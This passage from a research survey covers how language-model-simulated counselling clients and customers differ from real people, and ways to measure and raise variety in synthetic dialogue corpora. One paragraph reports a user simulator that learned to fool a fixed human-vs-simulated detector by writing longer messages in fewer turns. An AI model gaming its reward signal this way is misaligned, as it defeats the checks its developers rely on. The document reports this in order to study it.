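| ESConv (people) | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.019 |

With GPT-4o, the instructions moved the start of recovery about 40% of the way to the human figure and raised the share of positive endings from 53% to 58%. The client's response to emotional tone changed by only a thousandth of a bit in 100 chats, which could easily be chance. Responsiveness stayed low in the newer models too. Their recovery already began nearer the human point without the instructions, which moved GPT-6.1 Sol's further away. The share of relief that came in the last fifth of the chat improved in all four models. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it had been 81% without the instructions.

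Clients simulated by the newer models also tended not to stay recovered. Without the instruction, they sounded recovered in 17% to 24% of messages after first recovering, compared with 41% for GPT-4o and 53% for people. With it, the highest figure among the three was 28%.

The experiment may understate what instructions can do. The prompt asked for relief that follows from the counsellor's replies, but it still contained a message-by-message timetable, which conflicted with that request. Each chat was also generated in one pass. The experiment did not test a two-agent system like Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues', in which a resistance score changes with each therapist message.

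### Real crisis chats and therapy sessions

*Empath*, an earlier project by largely the same team, used a harder reference than ESConv. It analysed 2,478 anonymised chats in which people who identified as Black talked about grief with Crisis Text Line, an American text-message service. Of these chats, 90.9% began negative and 70.9% ended positive.

Real and synthetic chats differ mostly in the middle. Real texters in a negative mood were still negative in their next message 84.1% of the time, compared with 89.4% for synthetic texters. If those rates hold at every message, a negative mood lasts about 6.3 messages for real texters and 9.4 for synthetic ones. Real texters moved directly from a negative to a positive message in 14.9% of cases, compared with 10.3% for synthetic texters. The shift from hopeless to hopeful was among the ten most common in the real chats, while the ten most common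 in the synthetic chats included no shift from a negative to a positive emotion.

The real volunteers were also more specific. One told a parent whose child had died about an online community for bereaved parents, while a synthetic volunteer who was also giving information listed a national crisis line and the emergency room.

The real and synthetic chats are not perfectly matched. Privacy rules kept the real chats out of the generation process, so the synthetic ones covered a different mix of topics, and chats with little grief could unfold differently. For privacy, the researchers also had to label emotions with a small model on their own machines. The model sometimes misread African American Language. It labelled one message hopeful because the texter mentioned a son who understood, although the texter was describing how alone they felt.

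A study of spoken therapy, *Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives weaker support. The researchers collected 76 CBT sessions from public videos to form a dataset called RealCBT. They compared 58 of the sessions, which covered anxiety, self-esteem and relationships, with ten matched samples from Cactus. They used a dictionary that scores how pleasant, agitated and commanding each word is, rather than labels from a model, and averaged the scores over ten words at a time. These averages form an emotional arc, the path of a speaker's mood through the session.

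Agitation varied more over real sessions than over synthetic ones. The difference was large for whole dialogues (effect size 0.84) and moderate for counsellors alone (0.41). For clients, it was statistically significant in only six of the ten samples. Dictionary scoring doesn't distinguish "calm" from "not calm", so these figures are a better measure of the speakers' vocabulary than of their feelings.

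Wang and colleagues then correlated the arcs of pairs of sessions. For how pleasant the clients' words were, two real sessions correlated at only 0.015, so there was no common real arc for a synthetic client to follow. The correlation of 0.014 between real and synthetic sessions is therefore little evidence for the researchers' conclusion that synthetic clients fail to follow real ones. Two synthetic sessions correlated at 0.215, which is low but suggests that Cactus clients share a typical course that real clients lack.

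In the excerpts, a synthetic counsellor shows a lack of responsiveness by saying, "Let's explore that feeling more", which would fit almost any client in any session. A real counsellor asks, "Can you walk me through what happened when you started to feel anxious?"

### How a simulated client changes the counsellor

When an expert talks to a simulated client, the client's habits also shape what the expert writes. Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, compared 64 German practice chats in which students played the client with 74 in which a model did. Student counsellors wrote the other side in both groups, and the clients' cases were the same. A classifier then assigned each sentence to a category:

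| Share of the speaker's sentences | Human client | Model client |
|---|---|---|
| Client explains or clarifies the problem | 59.1% | 45.5% |
| Client talks about help and solutions | 10.7% | 17.6% |
| Client closes the conversation politely | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Counsellor reflects or clarifies facts | 26.1% | 36.4% |
| Counsellor steers the conversation | 23.2% | 12.2% |

The simulated clients laid out their problem quickly and moved on to solutions. Their counsellors used about half as much of their text for steering, and more of it for facts, than counsellors did with human clients. The human clients were asked more detailed questions about past attempts to solve the problem, such as what life was like when arguments were rarer.

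These percentages may not carry over to current systems. The model was Mixtral 8x7B, an old open model, the human clients were students playing a part, and the two groups used different chat software. Some of the steering was procedural, such as telling the client that the chat would last 60 minutes. Even so, the result matters for corpora that pair a human expert with a simulated speaker, like Chen and colleagues' coaching dialogues, because a simulated speaker who needs little prompting gives the expert few chances to show how to draw someone out.

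### Customers and chatbot users

Outside counselling, researchers can compare people and simulators on identical tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 451 people and 31 simulators 165 customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, such as changing a flight or returning an order. Both groups played the customer and dealt with the same AI assistant.

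When simulating users, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people (14.6% of turns compared with 7.3%), even when its instructions were clear. A real customer might give only a first name and say that they need help with a return, while a simulator tends to supply the full name, email address, order number and date. People also used more accusatory language when the assistant frustrated them. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

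Zhou and colleagues combined the measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Telling GPT-5-mini about the known differences and asking it to behave accordingly lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6 on a subset of 50 tasks, because some behaviours moved closer to people's while others moved further away. The human customers were also role-playing, and paid volunteers may be terser than customers with their own money at stake.

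Simulated users can be either more or less cooperative than real ones. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied real sessions from a mobile app where businesses hope customers will leave their contact details. In their test set, which they balanced on this outcome, 51.2% of the real customers did so. The figure was 79.7% for one general model playing the customer and 5.8% for another, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three models designed for role-play left their details in 10% to 26% of sessions. The models with low rates may avoid giving out personal information even when it is invented. Whatever the reason, telling simulators to be more difficult won't correct all of them.

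### Why assistant training produces polite clients

Companies turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and then rewarding the answers that people prefer. This trains the model to be complete, clear and courteous, and to do what the request asks. A prompt to play a client changes the subject matter but not these habits. The simulated client reveals most of the case file early and goes along with the counsellor's suggestions, because the model was trained to be informative and helpful. Real people who text a counsellor or a shop aren't trying to be helpful, and they type as little as they can.

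Two findings fit this explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT family, models that ranked higher in people's votes on their answers as assistants weren't reliably better at playing customers. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) had strong assistants play chatbot users. The two models whose opening messages they examined revealed 70% to 77% of what they wanted in those messages, compared with 56% for real users. The experiments don't compare the same model before and after assistant training, so the explanation remains an inference.

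### Training simulators on human turns

If assistant habits cause the problem, a model trained on real dialogues to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's should do better. Chen, Pan and colleagues trained a fairly small open model this way on 8,040 customer-service sessions. They then showed annotators a real and a simulated dialogue for the same customer profile and asked which was human. Annotators correctly identified the simulated dialogue in more than 98% of cases when it came from a general model, but in only 61.8% when it came from the fine-tuned model.

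The simulator sounded more human but made the wrong decisions, leaving contact details in only 12.2% of sessions. The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores for its output. The score compared the simulated customer's interest with the real customer's at each turn, allowing one to become interested faster than the other, and checked whether both ended with the same level of interest. After this training, the simulator left contact details in 50.5% of sessions and matched the individual customer's decision in 79.2%, compared with 51% to 58% for general models. Annotators now picked out the human 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

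Gul and colleagues did something similar with logs of people using chatbots. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, learned first from real users' turns and then from rewards for conveying the whole task, ending at the right time and sounding natural. To reward natural-sounding messages, they trained a detector to tell real users from simulated ones, and retrained it every 25 steps as the simulator improved. When the detector was not retrained, the simulator learned to fool it by writing longer messages in fewer turns.

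In tests of the user simulator UserLM-2.0, a conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the task, ended properly, avoided basic faults such as swapping roles, and passed as human with at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% for real users, 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt. UserLM-2.0 used about 59 words for each piece of information it conveyed, compared with 34 for real users and 83 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

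Much of the remaining gap appears on complex tasks. When a task contained seven pieces of information, 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, against 82% of real ones. Reinforcement learning made the simulator much better at its task, but a detector trained specifically on its output still recognised it easily. On average, that detector gave the simulator's conversations a 9% chance of being human, down from 25% before reinforcement learning.

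Without the reinforcement learning stage, training on human turns often produces a simulator that sounds right but loses track of the task. This would explain why four models trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour scored 46.9 to 67.2 on the index that Zhou and colleagues used, below most of the general models. One of the four sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

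The method is hard to apply to counselling because it needs thousands of real clients' messages, and a simulator trained on them might repeat private details. An organisation that already holds transcripts could train a client simulator on its own machines, but it would have to check the output for its clients' information before publishing any dialogues. There is some evidence that the skill transfers, since the simulator trained on app customers also beat the general models on financial customer service, which it had never seen. Both are customer service, though, so the result may not extend to counselling, especially with clients who may be suicidal.

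### Why quality ratings miss these gaps

Raters who read one dialogue at a time miss that a simulated client's replies depend only weakly on the counsellor's, just as they miss that a corpus is uniform, because both faults appear only across many dialogues. When the dependence is weak, clients express relief at about the same point whether or not the counsellor's replies were good.

Rating scales can also favour the less realistic version, because they commonly score the warmth of the replies, the counsellor's technique and whether the client is better off at the end. Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues' sessions with resistant clients lost points for this reason. Gong and colleagues note that synthetic or reconstructed counselling data has matched and even exceeded real data on measures such as the bond between client and counsellor.

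Model judges make this worse because they have been exposed to the same style of writing. When GPT-5.1 filled in the customers' survey after the service tasks, it rated the AI assistant more human-like than the people had, by more than half the scale. Gul and colleagues tried replacing their detector with model judges to reward natural behaviour. Simulators trained with a judge's score from 1 to 5 passed as human 14.0% of the time, and those trained with a judge's choice between a real and a simulated conversation passed 24.5% of the time. Simulators trained with no reward for naturalness passed 42.0% of the time, and those trained with the retrained detector passed 71.8% of the time.

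A builder who uses two-agent generation can test directly whether the simulated client responds to what the counsellor says. The builder replaces the counsellor's message with a dismissive one, such as "Everyone has problems", at a few hundred points in the finished dialogues and has the client answer again. A real person would usually pull back or get annoyed. If the simulated client's mood improves about as often as it did after the original messages, the counsellor's words aren't causing the improvement, however highly the dialogues score.

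## Measuring and increasing variety in a synthetic corpus

A simulated client may react believably to every reply and still appear, barely changed, in hundreds of other dialogues. Most of these near-copies are wasted, because a model learns little from the hundredth version of a conversation that it didn't learn from the first few.

Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured how quickly near-duplicates build up. They asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for five exam questions 200 times, clearing the conversation between requests. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The figure was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. The model cannot see its earlier output, so nothing steers it away from repeating itself.

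### Why a model repeats itself

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text and samples from those probabilities. Suppose a model gives three openings for the warehouse worker's first message probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. About 600 of 1,000 dialogues will start with the first opening. Two dialogues picked at random will share an opening with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. The inverse, 1/0.46, is about 2.2, so the three openings provide as much variety as about 2.2 equally likely ones.

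The usual first remedy is to raise the temperature setting, which makes less likely words come up more often. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times at a fairly high temperature. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. At double the temperature, with a filter to keep the text coherent, the figure was still 61%.

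Dividing a corpus among three companies' models probably won't triple its variety, because different models tend to give similar answers to the same request. The average similarity between their answers was 0.71 to 0.82, and the 1,250 metaphors about time fell mainly into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Longer texts show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) found that stories by ten models resembled one another more than human stories written from the same kind of prompt. A single story by a leading model could pass for a person's work, but a set of such stories varied less than a set written by different people. Telling the models what to avoid and changing the temperature made little difference.

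### Where the sameness comes from

One explanation is the preference stage of assistant training, which rewards the answers people choose. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to choose familiar text, so the model learns to give typical answers. Specific training examples can also make a model repeat itself. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its assistant training.

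Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the problem further back, to base models, which have only learned to continue text. They first examined four open models after each stage of assistant training. Answers were already very much alike after the first stage, which trains on example answers, and the preference stage made them only slightly more alike.

The researchers then fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. The model still favoured one image for four of the five topics. Adding one metaphor that used the favoured image for a test topic raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%. A single example with an unusual image, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect. The model adopted an unusual image for time only after training on the same example five to seven times.

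The base model's output lost variety even without fine-tuning. The model gave varied images when asked simply to complete a sentence about time, but when the words "Sure! Happy to help." came before the same request, it compared time to a river in 87 of 100 attempts.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that models learn their typical answers from ordinary text and that assistant training brings them out. Their evidence comes from metaphors on five topics, and they didn't examine the text on which the base models were trained. Preference training could also strengthen a habit that was already there, so the explanations are compatible. The chat format may contribute too. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating a user's message from the model's reply narrow the range of answers, even at high temperature. For anyone building a corpus, the experiment with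 unusual metaphors suggests that a few surprising examples may not change a model's habits.

### When fine-tuning restores variety

A model can learn to vary its answers as much as people do if it sees enough human answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, calculated how often two answers to the same question match, as in the example of the three openings, and divided the model's figure by the human one. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's, and a ratio of 2 means it offers half as many effective choices as people do.

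They had four small models answer opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth started closer to 1. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of a ratio of 1 on all three surveys. With fewer examples, the fourth model got worse, and its ratio on one survey reached 2.22. When the same four models wrote computer programs, two of them produced more varied solutions than human programmers did.

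Choosing one answer from a short list is much simpler than holding a conversation, so the threshold of 3,000 may not apply to dialogue. In *DIAL* (2025), a project to simulate users of a support service, the variety of the simulators' wording rose as their training set grew from 10,000 to 40,000 examples. It fell between 40,000 and 160,000, when the simulators learned common patterns at the expense of rare ones. Skobelev and colleagues stopped their survey training early, which may be why they saw no such reversal. Most builders of expert corpora have far fewer than 3,000 real conversations, so they need other ways to increase variety and a way to measure it.

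### The participation ratio

An embedding turns each dialogue into a point, and a corpus becomes a cloud of points. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the independent directions in which the cloud spreads and the variance, or amount of spread, along each. The participation ratio converts those variances into an effective number of directions:

PR = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

Here λ is the variance along one direction, and the sums run over all directions. For variances of 4, 1 and 1, the sum is 6 and its square is 36. The sum of the squares is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18, so the ratio is 36/18 = 2. The cloud spreads in three directions, but the ratio is below 3 because one direction dominates. Three equal variances would give 3, and a cloud stretched along a single line would give 1. The same calculation gave 2.2 for the three openings, using each opening's probability where this one uses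 each direction's share of the variance.

The ratio does not measure how large the differences are. Variances of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 also give a ratio of 2, so a corpus of near-copies that differ in many small ways can score as well as a varied one. A builder should therefore also report the average distance between dialogues.

It also depends on how many dialogues go into it, because n points can spread in at most n − 1 directions. Small samples understate the ratio, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which uses it to study the insides of language models, notes that they do so most when the true value is high. If the points are roughly normally distributed, a useful approximation is:

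1 / PR_measured ≈ 1 / PR_true + 1 / n

A corpus with a true ratio of 45 would score about 24 on a sample of 51 dialogues and about 40 on a sample of 401. The scores of two corpora are comparable only when the samples are the same size.

### Mode coverage

The participation ratio can be high even if a corpus lacks a whole type of conversation. Mode coverage checks for this by sorting real conversations into patterns, or modes, and counting how many appear in the synthetic data. Suppose that in real counselling sessions the client opens up steadily, resists and then opens up, resists throughout, makes progress and then relapses, or leaves early. If the synthetic sessions follow only the first two of these five patterns, the coverage is two out of five.

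To measure mode coverage, the builder has to decide how many dialogues must show a pattern before it counts as present, since one example among 1,000 teaches a model almost nothing. The measure also requires real conversations, and it can't detect a missing pattern that the real sample also lacks. A corpus with 200 copies of one dialogue for each pattern would get a perfect score for mode coverage, so it makes sense to use both measures.

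### Asking for variety in the prompt

The easiest remedies change only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers at once and an estimate of each one's probability. A version of the prompt in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) ends by telling the model to sample the responses at random from the full distribution. For the warehouse worker, a builder could ask for ten first messages with their probabilities and start a separate dialogue from each.

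Asking a model for a list of answers makes it describe the range of possible answers instead of drawing from it. This technique relies on a gap between what models can describe and what they do. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model may correctly state how often each answer should occur but still give the same answer almost every time. One of the paper's test prompts states that the model chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that this collapse onto one answer gets worse at every stage of assistant training.

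The probabilities in verbalized sampling may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 87% of the possible answers with verbalized sampling and 93% with the plain request. For a small Llama model, verbalized sampling was ahead by about one percentage point. Verbalized sampling also doesn't remove habits of style. In the synthetic life stories of *Synonymix* (2026), the facts differed from person to person, but several stories mentioned a "fluorescent lamp" and a "kitchen floor", and similar markers remained after a switch to verbalized sampling.

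Asking the model for a list of whole dialogues works poorly. When Tabarsi and colleagues requested several conversations between parents and teenagers at a time, the results followed almost identical patterns. Lists are better suited to short items such as openings, client histories or outlines, which the model can then expand one at a time. *Gacha Decoding* describes a similar method that first samples a plan at a high temperature and then has the model write it out at the normal temperature, so the plans provide variety and the wording stays coherent.

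Another approach is to keep track of what the generator has already produced. Lingo and Chhajer's system discards ideas that the model rates as obvious, as well as any whose embedding has a similarity above 0.85 to that of an earlier idea. Before each batch, it also rewrites the prompt to list recent ideas, overcrowded areas and neglected categories. The final batches contained no near-duplicates, but this was almost guaranteed because the score used the same 0.85 threshold as the filter. Better evidence comes from grouping the packaging ideas by meaning with a different embedding model. The full system produced 17 or 18 groups in each of three runs, while plain prompting produced 2, 14 and 17. Deleting duplicates without rewriting the prompt produced 9 groups in its only run.

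A strict filter can also remove too many examples. For the exam questions, the 0.85 threshold left 54 training examples, and a classifier trained on them had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 12.7%. Loosening the threshold to 0.90 left 164 examples and raised the score to 44.9%.

These tests used short ideas. Whole conversations are harder to compare because two dialogues can share a structure without sharing a topic. *A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026) therefore compares spoken conversations by their timing and sequence of actions as well as by meaning. For each scenario, it shows the model a small, varied set of earlier conversations so that the model can avoid repeating them.

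Asking a model to invent the people in the dialogues introduces bias. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models create roles for simulated group chats. Professionals make up 10.4% of workers worldwide but made up 27% to 62% of the roles, depending on the model. Farm workers and people in basic manual jobs make up 40.2% of workers but at most 6.4% of the roles. A model would therefore rarely invent a client who works in a warehouse unless prompted to. Messages from different speakers were also more alike when a model, rather than people, had written the roles. Drawing ages, occupations and circumstances from a list that reflects the real client group is safer.

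### Choosing the differences before writing

Stolte and Fetzer make most of these choices in a program, which they released as conversim, before a model writes any dialogue. The full procedure for their German consultations about sexually transmitted infections has five steps:

1. Design the medical form once, by hand. It is a typed record, which means that each field accepts only certain values. Condom use, for example, can be always, mostly, sometimes, never or not discussed.
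2. For each dialogue, draw the settings at random. There are seven types of conversation, seven styles, nine patient profiles, three levels of health knowledge, six structures and five places, such as a queer health centre. Half of the patients speak one of three dialects, and 20% of conversations open with small talk. The program also picks one of five clinician personas and one of eight patient personas.
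3. Have a fast model fill in the form to suit those settings, and reject any form with an invalid value.
4. Make a topic plan. A program orders up to 15 topics, from the reason for the visit to the delivery of test results, and drops any that the form leaves empty. About ten remain.
5. Have a second model write the dialogue from the settings, personas, form and plan. It must convey every completed field and avoid every topic marked as not discussed.

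The main settings in step 2 allow 39,690 combinations before personas and dialects, and the form allows about 10²⁰. These numbers say little about the result, because a model can write much the same conversation around different facts. Stolte and Fetzer therefore measured the finished text. They compared 401 dialogues from the full procedure with 51 from an earlier version that had no random settings or topic plan. They also included two medical corpora in English, MedDialog, which contains real exchanges between doctors and patients, and PriMock57, in which clinicians consult with trained role-players. Every figure in the table is for 51 conversations:

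| Corpus | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Dialogues without the random settings and topic plan | 9.2 |
| Dialogues from the full procedure | 23.3 |
| MedDialog | 24.3 |
| PriMock57 | 18.3 |

The full procedure spread its variation over about two and a half times as many directions as the earlier version. In 200 random samples of 51 dialogues, its ratio mostly lay between 20.3 and 26.3, compared with 9.2 for the earlier version. On all 401 dialogues its ratio was 41.5, close to what the approximation gives for a true value of 45. The same approximation gives a true ratio of about 11 for the earlier version, so small samples probably made the difference look smaller than it is.

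Average distance would have given the opposite ranking. Dialogues in the earlier version were slightly further apart (0.089 against 0.076), because they differed a lot in a few respects and hardly at all in others.

The comparison with human conversations is less certain because each conversation's embedding was the average of its sentence embeddings, which makes shorter conversations look more varied. At 401 conversations, MedDialog's ratio was 53.0 and the full procedure's was 41.5. When Stolte and Fetzer cut their own dialogues to eight sentences to match MedDialog's length, their ratio rose to 59.3. The synthetic dialogues fall within the human range, but these figures don't show which corpus is more varied.

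The researchers then tested whether the extra variety helps a model learn. They fine-tuned Apertus 8B, an open model, to fill in the form from a transcript, using 51 of either the earlier dialogues or the varied ones. The model got 52.5% of the fields right before fine-tuning, 57.5% after training on the earlier dialogues and 64.8% after training on the varied ones. The model trained on the varied dialogues did better than the other fine-tuned model on 22 of the 28 test conversations.

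Those test conversations, named StiReal, are 28 scripts that the full procedure generated and people acted out, not real consultations. The researchers then corrected the transcripts by hand. Acting adds spoken wording and slips, but the topics, structure and patients come from the same generator as the varied training set, which gives the model trained on that set an advantage. The earlier dialogues also used an older version of the form, so the model trained on them may have learned a slightly different task. The researchers trained each model only once. The 7.3-point difference therefore shows that matching the generator's variation helps on the generator's own conversations, but the gain on real consultations is unknown.

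Other experiments support varying the style in advance. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) used synthetic dialogues to train two classifiers that recognise what a customer wants. Varying the style improved both classifiers, while varying the topics improved only one, and only slightly. The researchers suggest that varied style stops a classifier from linking a way of writing to a label. For example, if every resistant client in a counselling corpus writes in short, lower-case messages, a classifier may learn to treat lower case as a sign of resistance. Specifying the style during generation worked better than rewriting the dialogues afterwards.

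Specifying a user identity and a planned sequence of actions can also make synthetic dialogues more varied. When the system in *LLM-Driven Multi-Turn Task-Oriented Dialogue Synthesis for Realistic Reasoning* (2026) generated dialogues from a scene description alone, some pairs were identical. Adding these two inputs markedly widened the range of topics.

### Drawing outlines in proportion to a reward

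A topic plan written by hand contains only the courses of conversation its designer thought of. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026) instead trains a small network to write outlines from real conversations. An outline is a sequence of labelled moves, such as a student explaining a problem, a tutor asking a question and the student making an attempt. A language model then writes one message for each move.

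The network learns from a reward, a score for how closely an outline resembles real ones. Part of the reward depends on the whole outline, including its length, the share of each move and how long the student stays confused. The rest depends on how often each move follows the previous one in real sessions. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the outline with the highest reward. If three outlines have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, it learns to write the first every time. A generative flow network learns to write each outline with probability proportional to its reward, so it would write these three 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

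Training achieves this by reducing an error for each outline:

error = (log Z + log P − log R)²

R is the outline's reward, P is the probability that the network writes it, and Z is the network's estimate of the total reward, here 10. The second outline has a reward of 3, so its error is zero when P is 0.3 (10 × 0.3 = 3). If the network writes that outline half the time, the error is (log 5 − log 3)², or about 0.26, and training pushes P down. Builders who want more of a rare type of conversation can raise its reward. Raising the third outline's reward from 1 to 3 would change the three outlines' shares to 50%, 25% and 25%.

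The researchers trained the network on 2,500 tutoring conversations in mathematics, labelled with 24 kinds of moves, and compared it with two alternatives. One was a language model that wrote complete conversations from examples and a scenario taken from real data. The other used reinforcement learning with the same reward. The table shows results with GPT-5.6 Terra writing the text, along with the scores of real conversations:

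| Measure | Language model alone | Reinforcement learning | Flow network | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the real conversations (1 is best) | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Resemblance to the real conversations (1 is best) | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| How well a classifier separates them from real ones (0 is best, 100 is worst) | 95.0 | 94.1 | 71.5 | 9.4 |
| F1 for predicting whether confusion was resolved | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
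| F1 for predicting a breakthrough | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| F1 for predicting off-topic drift | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The coverage score, a finer version of mode coverage, measures whether each real conversation has a synthetic one nearby, with distance based on 47 features such as the rate of each move. The researchers also sorted real sessions into seven modes. Reinforcement learning produced mostly one mode, and the flow network reproduced more modes than the language model alone did.

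Even so, a classifier could easily tell the flow network's conversations from real ones. Much of the difference was in length. When a language model wrote the words for outlines taken from real tutoring sessions, the classifier still scored 44.5, but its score fell to 2.7 when the researchers removed features such as message length. Better planning can't fix the difference in length, because the language model decides how much each speaker writes. On the flow network's own outlines, the classifier scored about 65 without those features, so the planned moves also differed from real ones.

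The coverage result describes the plans more than the dialogues. For the synthetic dialogues, the researchers took the moves from the plans and didn't check whether the text contained them. If a plan called for a student to express frustration and the model wrote a polite question, the dialogue still counted as containing frustration.

The last three rows of the table give scores for classifiers trained on synthetic conversations and tested on real ones. The flow network clearly improved the scores for resolved confusion. For breakthroughs, its advantage was negligible with GPT-5.6 Terra but larger with Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.81, against 0.69 for the language model alone). The classifiers learned little about off-topic drift from any synthetic corpus; always giving the most common answer scores 0.48 on that label.

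Results were weaker on ESConv, the peer-support chats that Gong and colleagues used as their reference. With Gemini writing the text, the flow network's coverage was 0.50, against 0.42 for the language model alone, but its conversations resembled the real ones less (0.52 against 0.78). The researchers trained that network on about 1,000 chats and nine kinds of moves. They didn't test whether the ESConv dialogues help train a classifier.

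The method's main drawback in expert fields is the amount of data it needs. AnnoMI has 133 labelled conversations, and a network trained on so few would probably learn patterns specific to those sessions. With a small corpus, experts could list the courses that sessions commonly take, assign each a share and have a program draw one for each dialogue. This requires no training, but the dialogues would again follow only the courses that someone thought to list.

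### Why a larger corpus may be no more varied

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* that generating more dialogues can achieve little, even when each costs only a cent. They extracted a patient profile from each of 256 real consultations in a hospital's cardiology department, then varied the patients' ages, symptoms, emotions and ways of speaking to create 5,120 profiles. Two models, playing doctor and patient, used these profiles to produce 9,714 dialogues.

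The researchers measured word diversity as the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. It was 0.0426 for a sample of 256 synthetic dialogues, 0.0120 for 4,096 and 0.0090 for all 9,714. Most of this drop would occur in human text too, because any growing collection repeats common words faster than it adds new ones. The total word count grew about 37-fold, from 0.4 million to 15 million, while the number of distinct words, calculated from the ratios, grew about eightfold. The ratio is therefore useful only for comparing corpora of the same size.

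Measures that don't shrink as a corpus grows are more informative. Word entropy, which reflects how evenly a text uses its vocabulary, was 8.25 for 256 synthetic dialogues and 8.27 for 9,714. The spread of conversation lengths barely changed either. Synthetic consultations averaged 42 turns, with a standard deviation of 4.3 in the small sample and 4.5 in the full set, while real ones averaged 34 turns with a standard deviation of 12.3. Gong and colleagues likewise found that a larger sample didn't necessarily contain more kinds of recovery from clients' distress.

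A builder can tell when a generator has stopped adding variety by producing dialogues in batches and measuring each new one's distance from its nearest neighbour in the existing corpus. In Lingo and Chhajer's test of plain prompting, this distance fell from 1.0 to about 0.2 within 60 batches of five ideas. Once the distance levels off, fifty new case descriptions are likely to add more variety than another thousand dialogues generated from the old ones.

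## Drift in long conversations, in label frequencies and over repeated rounds

Drift within individual conversations can change how often each label appears across the corpus. Both kinds of drift can build up if the builder generates new dialogues from the synthetic ones.

### Clients who start to sound like counsellors

The client in Gong and colleagues' two-agent chats sometimes drifted out of role. Such drift adds turns to the corpus that fit no client label. For example, the warehouse worker might write in his fifteenth message, "That sounds hard. What would help you feel supported?" A counselling model trained on the dialogue would learn to answer that message.

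*SPASM* (2026) offers some hypotheses about the cause. In a long conversation, the client model may fall back on the assistant habits that make simulated clients so cooperative. It also keeps reading supportive, advisory messages from the other model, which lead it to write similar ones. Because each model reads the other's output, a small slip by one can lead to a larger slip by the other until both write alike.

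Mutual imitation of this kind is common when models talk to each other. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents in three kinds of business transaction and one advisory setting. Depending on the model and the setting, an agent dropped its role and mirrored its partner in up to 70% of conversations. Advanced reasoning models still did so in 32.8% of conversations, and more reasoning effort didn't help. The problem appeared after about seven turns per agent, and each side takes 20 turns in a 40-message counselling chat.

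There is also some evidence of drift in models' internal activity. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) uses a direction in that activity that corresponds to writing as a user, and scores how strongly each simulated message aligns with it. Across 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, the score fell as turns accumulated under all four prompts tested. Demographic details about the user raised the average score slightly but made the decline steeper, and descriptions of the user's writing style lowered the average. A longer persona therefore doesn't necessarily keep a model in the user role.

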